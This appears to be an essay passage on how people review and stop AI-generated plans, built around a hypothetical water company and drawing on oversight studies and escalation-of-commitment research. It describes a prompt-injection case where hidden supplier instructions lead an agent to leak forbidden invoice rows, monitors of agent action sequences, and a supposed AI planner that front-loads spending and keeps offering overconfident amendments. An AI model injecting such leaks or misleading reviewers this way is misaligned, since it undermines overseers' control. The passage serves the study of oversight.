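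Better models may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Using a different kind of AI judge may not provide an independent check either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another type of model built for judging. None of these studies tested AI systems on ten-year plans, but they give the company little reason to treat three AI approvals as three independent pieces of evidence.

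For the water company, the reviewers' independence depends more on what they look at than on who they are. Three honest engineers who study the same sampling points will all miss dilution. It might be caught by a crew that cuts open a pipe, or by an analyst who multiplies the bacteria count by the flow to see whether the total number of bacteria has fallen.

### Reviewing a plan that anyone can read

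People can have a high false pass rate even when they understand every word of a plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation with an AI assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned the steps into actions. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

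Three of the plans had flaws: those for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The plans for setting an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues called this trust *calibrated* if a participant trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a lesser one. Calibrated trust averaged about 0.50 in all four groups. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also score 0.50. The results for individual tasks suggest that many participants came close to doing that. Calibrated trust was between 0.75 and 0.97 on the correct plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed ones.

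This measure is a little harsh, because the assistant could sometimes carry out a flawed plan successfully. When nobody intervened, the credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time. The currency plan is a cleaner test. The tutorial had explained that the assistant could take only one action per step, but one step of this plan contained two transactions, so the assistant left one out. The plan failed every time in the groups that couldn't edit it, yet 80–89% of the people in those groups trusted it.

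Editing the plans raised the success rate of the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of plans that were already correct from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Across all six tasks, execution accuracy ranged only from 0.47, when people could edit the plan but not correct the actions, to 0.56, when they could do both.

Correcting actions during execution helped most with the trip task, where the plan was correct but the assistant often chose an itinerary that broke the instructions. Participants who could intervene got the right result 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for those who could not. This gives some support for a review at each stage, although most attempts still failed even with intervention.

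GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current systems, which would probably make fewer of these errors. The reviewers' task was relatively easy because the plans were short and readable, dealt with familiar tasks, and came with a written request to compare them against. But the participants were online workers who earned a bonus of 5 pence for each good plan or correct result, so they had less reason to check carefully than people responsible for a water supply.

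### Checks that cannot find the fault

Reviewers can also work hard but check the wrong things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write short programs with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program passed the supplied tests but contained a fault planted by the researchers. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

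Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 65 tasks they checked something beyond the supplied tests, but in 23 they did only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

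One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example was unlikely to reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a participant had to suspect that the program might mishandle refunds. For the water company, taking the usual readings is like rerunning the supplied example, and sampling the pipe wall is like entering the charge and refund.

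Knowledge seems to help people choose the right test. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. The water engineers are beginners in the chemistry the planner uses, despite their expertise on pipes.

An orderly account of the work may reassure reviewers without helping them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of an AI agent that uses a web browser. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent than people who had used the old one.

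The company could estimate its own false pass rate by planting flaws, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. Its engineers would write plans with known flaws, mix them with sound ones and count how many of the flawed plans the reviewers caught. If the reviewers caught nine out of nine, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 29% of such flaws. But the engineers can plant only flaws they understand, so the exercise wouldn't test how reviewers handle a flaw hidden in the planner's unfamiliar chemistry.

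### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Reviewing actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from their combination. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor and allows the agent to send files, but the report contains the invoice rows that the user had forbidden it to send.

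Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what reviewers need to see in such cases. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, and each volunteer judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, some only when combined with earlier steps.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
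|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect of the action and the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the same facts around their consequence may have helped further, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues estimated that this arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 out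 of 30 with either screen, possibly because one sentence about the combined effect is too short to explain a long chain.

They also tested the software that would write these summaries, which records where the contents of each file came from. It flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, one AI agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, while the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. Without its memory of earlier steps, the software caught only 16 of 80 violations that had built up over several steps, compared with 69 with it.

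Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues warn that reviewers who rely on a summary may approve something harmful if the summary is wrong but sounds certain, so each claim should link to its evidence and show where evidence is missing. They also note that a screen that leads people to reject everything would lower unsafe approvals but be useless. Finally, real reviewers would see far fewer violations than these volunteers did, so they might get used to approving.

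The method works best when the user has said in advance what must not happen and a computer can trace every item. The water company can set limits on lead and pressure, but it can't write a rule against a harm nobody has thought of. Its engineers also can't trace a loosened deposit through the pipes the way software traces a row through a set of files.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with an internal model that could work on its own for long periods. Actions that looked acceptable one at a time could together produce an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

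OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, and it restored limited access. It gives no detection rates. OpenAI also already knew what had gone wrong in those cases, whereas the water company's reviewers would be looking for a problem they had never seen.

Outside tests suggest such monitors still miss a good deal. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed what software did without causing any existing test to fail. They gave eight AI models the software and its written requirements, and none came close to a perfect score. Most did better when the researchers grouped the evidence by what each part of the software did, so arranging the evidence may help AI reviewers as well as human ones.

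### What the reviewers should have in front of them

At each checkpoint, the reviewers should compare the network with its condition before stage one, not just at the last meeting, so that they see the plan's accumulated effect. Suppose each stage raises the pressure by half a bar and moves a tenth of the city onto the new supply. After five stages, the pressure is 2.5 bar higher and half the city depends on the new supply. The reviewers can ask whether they would have approved all of this on the first day. They should also count the alternatives the company has lost, even if no single stage removed many.

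The operators should also compare the results with the forecasts that the planner wrote down before stage one, and mark each forecast as right, wrong or not yet due. The "not yet due" label keeps them from concluding that a harm didn't happen when it hasn't had time to appear. A run of correct forecasts gives them reason to rely on the planner's next forecast of the same kind, but they should not treat it as a sign of good intentions.

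The most useful page would set out where the rival explanations part. For the water company, it might look like this:

| Measurement | If the plan cleans the pipes | If it only dilutes the contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Count at the usual sampling points | Falls | Falls |
| Total bacteria leaving both networks each day | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Deposits on the pipe walls | Clean | Still contaminated |
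| Count after crews close the joining valves for a month | Stays low | Rises again |

The measurement in the first row can't help the reviewers choose, even if the company repeats it, but any of the other rows could. Closing the valves would also show whether the company can still separate the networks, though crews should try it in one district first in case the change in flow disturbs the deposits.

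The table covers only the explanations somebody has thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people can't list every way an AI agent might fail, because developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions. The reviewers could also track hospital admissions and customer complaints, though these might reveal an unforeseen harm only after people had fallen ill.

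The timing of a review matters as much as the choice of measurement. If two explanations predict different results only in stage two, reviewers can't use stage one's results to tell which is right, and a sleeper effect may delay the difference even longer. Consulting the reviewers after the irreversible step would be too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls such a request "notification rather than control". Reviewers could ask for a smaller version of stage two that would reveal the difference earlier, perhaps a temporary treatment unit serving one district. If no such test exists, they will have learned more about costs and feasibility, but nothing more about whether the plan is good or harmful.

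## Whether reviewers stop a plan that is under way

Suppose the water company's crews cut open some pipes after stage one and find the deposits intact, and the reviewers correctly conclude that the plan has only diluted the contamination. The review still protects nobody unless they stop the plan.

Psychologists use the term *escalation of commitment* for persisting with a failing course of action, often by putting more money into it. "Commitment" here means the decision-maker's attachment to the plan, not the loss of alternatives.

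### Staw's experiment and its replications

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on escalation. In it, 240 business students played an executive at a company with falling earnings. Some chose which of two product lines would receive an extra $10 million, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. The students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two lines.

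Giving more money to a failing product line isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may need the money more. Staw therefore compared students who had chosen the failing line with students who had inherited it. Those who had chosen it gave it far more money.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's task to 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, excluding those who had finished suspiciously quickly or slowly. The participants gave more money to successful lines than to failing ones, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice (p = 0.83). The sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. But unlike Staw's students, the participants did not have to justify their first choice in writing, which may have weakened their attachment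 to it.

Other replication attempts have had mixed results. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists this failure and a 2022 study with a mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw.

The evidence is better for the *sunk-cost effect*, in which people continue because they have already spent money or effort. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment in which people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a clearly better one. About 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to value what they own. A meta-analysis of 98 measurements also found clear evidence of the sunk-cost effect, though its size depended on the type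 of decision. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years.

The water company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will stick with a bad plan because they chose it, but it has good reason to guard against arguments about money already spent.

### Money spent and the cost of leaving

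When the exit cost is high enough, continuing a plan that has failed its review can lose less than stopping it. A reviewer may then be right to continue, but would be wrong to do so because of the 10 million already spent on stage one.

Both reviewers would vote the same way, so an observer could not tell from the votes that their reasons differ. To tell the reasons apart, the reviewers can imagine they were given the half-finished network this morning, with the same exit cost but nothing spent on stage one. If they would stop in that position, they should stop now.

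Continuing a plan can also be in the reviewers' interest even when it is bad for the company. In three experiments with 3,888 people, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021, *Staying the course*) found that people put more trust in decision-makers who keep investing in a failing course of action than in those who don't. A manager who abandons a failing plan may therefore damage her reputation even if she saves the company money.

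People who want a project to go ahead can exploit this reluctance to stop. A nuclear-industry executive once said that nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion construction project, so the industry should start building more plants before its opponents noticed. An AI planner that had learned to favour plans people finish might similarly schedule spending early, even if this did not make stopping more expensive.

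### Projects that can always be redefined

Management researchers have argued over whether real-options reasoning works in organisations that find it hard to stop projects. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that a series of investments is not automatically a series of options. An oil company that buys drilling rights knows it will later decide whether to drill. But a firm developing a new material may discover that the material could serve a different market. As the possible uses multiply, it becomes harder to say what result would show that the project had failed.

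When a material fails a test, the firm investing in it learns only that the material doesn't suit one use. Supporters can always propose another use, so the firm may keep investing without ever deciding that the whole project is worthwhile. Organisations can prevent this by fixing a project's aims in advance, but they may then fail to use valuable discoveries made along the way.

Rita McGrath and colleagues agreed with parts of this argument but disagreed with others, including its definition of a real option and its view of effective resource allocation. A supporter of options reasoning can argue that the freedom to redefine a project is valuable in itself, and that firms can control it with budgets and deadlines. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal replied that their critics were treating a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. A firm that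 makes stopping easier will also abandon some projects that would have led to something new.

In the project to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule, a strict rule to stop after the first round of failures would have prevented the repair that made the project succeed. But the chemists could justify continuing because they had found a likely cause of the failures and could test their explanation.

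### A planner with another explanation

The water engineers are in a weaker position. If the bacteria return after stage one, the planner might explain that the winter was unusually cold and propose an amended stage. If that fails too, it can attribute the failure to the age of the pipes. The planner may do this without trying to save its plan, because an AI system will usually suggest something when people ask it what to do next. Human project managers also explain away poor results, but a colleague with the right training can sometimes tell them that the excuse makes no sense, and nobody at the water company has that training.

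Suppose each amended stage costs 20 million and a success would be worth 60 million, with no exit cost. Trying once is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in three. The planner says each time that the chance is one in two, so the expected gain always appears to be

0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10 million.

If the true chance is one in ten, a company that keeps accepting this forecast will pay for ten stages on average, spending 200 million to gain 60 million. This can happen even if its reviewers avoid the sunk-cost error by ignoring past spending each time, because they also ignore past failures as evidence of how accurate the forecasts are.

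If a reviewer initially treats every possible success rate as equally likely and assumes that all the stages share the same rate, she will estimate the chance of success at 1/2 before the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. She would expect to break even on a second attempt and would refuse a third. If the planner describes each amendment as a fresh start, accepting that description means ignoring the earlier failures. She should accept it only if someone can show, with evidence the planner didn't produce, that the new stage removes the cause of the old failure.

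Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes a related process of "rational escalation", in which sunk costs make it reasonable to continue a project. Similarly, once the water company had paid for stage one, it could rationally continue after a pass from its reviewers, even though they were too unreliable for a pass to justify starting the plan.

### Weak gates in weapons programmes

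Officials at the US Department of Defense decide at formal milestones whether a weapons programme may continue. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has long urged the department to establish that a technology works before building a programme around it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department was still struggling to deliver new technology quickly and within budget. Some programmes had entered a rapid pathway with technology that needed more time to develop.

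The Pentagon plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion in its costliest programmes. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that GAO examined 104 programmes and found the average time to deliver a capability had risen to over 12 years. That figure is the total delivery time, not the delay the headline suggests. Several programmes had not set new delivery dates or were postponing important interim milestones. If managers postpone a milestone but keep the final date, they have less time to act on any problems the milestone reveals.

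The same problem appeared six years earlier in GAO's 18th annual assessment. Many programmes had not completed certain planning and testing steps before decisions, according to HSToday's *GAO: DoD's Drive to Deliver Capabilities Faster*. Officials held the reviews without some of the knowledge that could have justified a refusal.

These findings show that an organisation with milestones, auditors and decades of experience can still let programmes proceed before the evidence for them is ready. The water company would have the further difficulty of not knowing what evidence it lacked. The findings don't show how many programmes the department should have cancelled, because a late weapon may still be worth having and the armed forces may have no good substitute.

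### The hormone trial that stopped

Reviewers stopped a large medical trial in July 2002. The Women's Health Initiative had randomly assigned 16,608 American women aged 50 to 79 to take either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. Researchers hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease. According to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, the protocol named heart disease as the main benefit to monitor and breast cancer as the main harm.

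An independent Data and Safety Monitoring Board reviewed the American trial's results as they accumulated. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, an account of an Estonian trial that those results disrupted, describes the board's decisions. In 2000 and 2001, the board recommended telling the women that the hormones probably wouldn't protect their hearts, but it let the American trial continue because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. In 2002, the breast cancer results crossed a limit set in advance, and a combined index of health outcomes showed more harm than benefit.

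The trial then stopped after an average of 5.6 years of treatment instead of the planned 8.5. Its bad result didn't automatically end a separate trial of oestrogen alone. *Sex hormone associations with breast cancer risk* reports that the second trial continued until February 2004, when it also stopped early, mainly because of strokes.

The evidence of harm was not overwhelming. *State of the evidence 2017* (2017) gives a breast cancer rate 26% higher in the hormone group, with a 95% confidence interval from no increase to a 59% increase. *Progesterone from ovulatory menstrual cycles is an important cause of breast cancer* disputes the finding, partly because the increase was not statistically significant. But the board had to decide whether healthy women should keep taking the hormones for several more years, which did not require proof beyond doubt that the hormones caused cancer.

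Reviewers with a written lead limit could copy the board's rule, but the board had advantages that the water company lacks and could not easily reproduce. The board could compare treated women with a placebo group, it understood the diseases it was looking for, and the women could stop taking the pills.

### Looking at the data again and again

A board that checks results repeatedly has more chances to be misled by luck. Suppose a treatment has no effect and researchers use the usual 5% standard of significance. One test will wrongly show an effect 5% of the time. If they test the accumulating data at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the error rate rises:

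| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five independent tests would give at least one false finding 23% of the time. The figure here is lower because each look includes the data from earlier looks.

Researchers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Alternatively, they can demand overwhelming evidence early on and a standard close to the usual one at the end, which makes it harder for a few unusual early results to stop a trial.

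Reviewers can make the opposite mistake by waiting until a set of readings lets them continue. Suppose an ineffective treatment has a 5% chance of producing a passing set of readings in any month, independently of other months. If the reviewers continue after the first passing month, the treatment has a 46% chance of passing within a year. They should therefore decide in advance how many readings to take, as well as what score counts as passing.

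The company may reasonably require less evidence to stop because of harm than to declare success, so the reviewers don't have to use 5% for both limits. A false alarm about lead could make the company give up a useful treatment, but missing a real lead problem could poison children.

### How often people refuse an AI agent

People who supervise AI agents rarely refuse individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that people look more closely at a plan than at one of its steps. However, a rejection may just mean that the user wants a change, and these users often know enough about software to judge a plan.

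A high approval rate may also reflect good proposals. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%, but a reviewer who approves at random could have the same rate. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, in each session, replaced one of the permission requests they reviewed with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

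Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences than a water engineer would. The experiment also tested whether people noticed danger, not whether they would stop a project after recognising that it had failed. Still, the decline over a session suggests that reviewers should not be asked to approve every valve and every dose. The synthetic-fuel researchers suspected that three or four stopping points could be almost as good as continuous review, and fewer reviews would leave people more time for each.

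Some users remove the checkpoint by starting sessions in a mode that bypasses permission requests, as happened in a quarter of interactive sessions. The water company could effectively remove its own checkpoint if its directors began to treat the reviewers' approval as a formality.

### Rules for stopping

The first rule is to write down, before the stage begins, what result will end the plan. The hormone trial shows that a board can follow such a rule, though one case can't show how often boards do. A more flexible version has some experimental support. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which people stuck less with a failing course if they had planned to think carefully at a critical point. This kind of planning may help when nobody can foresee what information will arrive. The experiments didn't test whether a numerical limit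 works for a plan the reviewers don't understand.

The company should also write down how many amendments it will allow and what would justify one. An amended stage that doesn't meet those conditions would count as a new plan and need approval from the beginning. This recommendation follows from Adner and Levinthal's argument rather than from evidence, and it is subject to the trade-off they describe, since a stricter rule will lead the company to refuse more good repairs.

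People who did not start the plan should decide whether it continues. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*). In the Polish replication, responsibility for the first decision made no difference, which gives less reason to expect a benefit. New reviewers can also be influenced by the effort others have already put in. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more when a partner had invested effort, and when they believed the partner could see their decision. The company could therefore keep individual votes secret from the people who launched the plan, though this experiment didn't test secret votes in an organisation.

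Telling reviewers that they will have to account for their decisions may not be enough to make them stop a plan. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed 2021 replication of an influential experiment that tested accountability as a remedy for escalation. The researchers first followed the original closely, then tried a stronger form of accountability.

Finally, permission to continue should lapse unless the reviewers renew it. A missed meeting, a tied vote or a missing laboratory report would then stop the plan. The case for this rule rests more on argument than on evidence, and the rule could make reviewers more inclined to continue after bad news. In four experiments, people facing bad news escalated their commitment more when the choice presented continuing as action and stopping as inaction, and a renewal vote might present the choice that way.

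The company could reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to act to continue the plan, as well as to stop it. Permission for stage two might expire on 1 March unless the reviewers renew it, which they could do only if the pipe samples and lead readings had met limits they wrote down in advance. If they don't renew it, crews begin returning the affected district to the old chemistry on 2 March, using money the company set aside before stage one. The default has to be a safe state that crews know how to reach, because halting work on a half-joined network could leave customers in more danger than either finishing the plan or undoing it.
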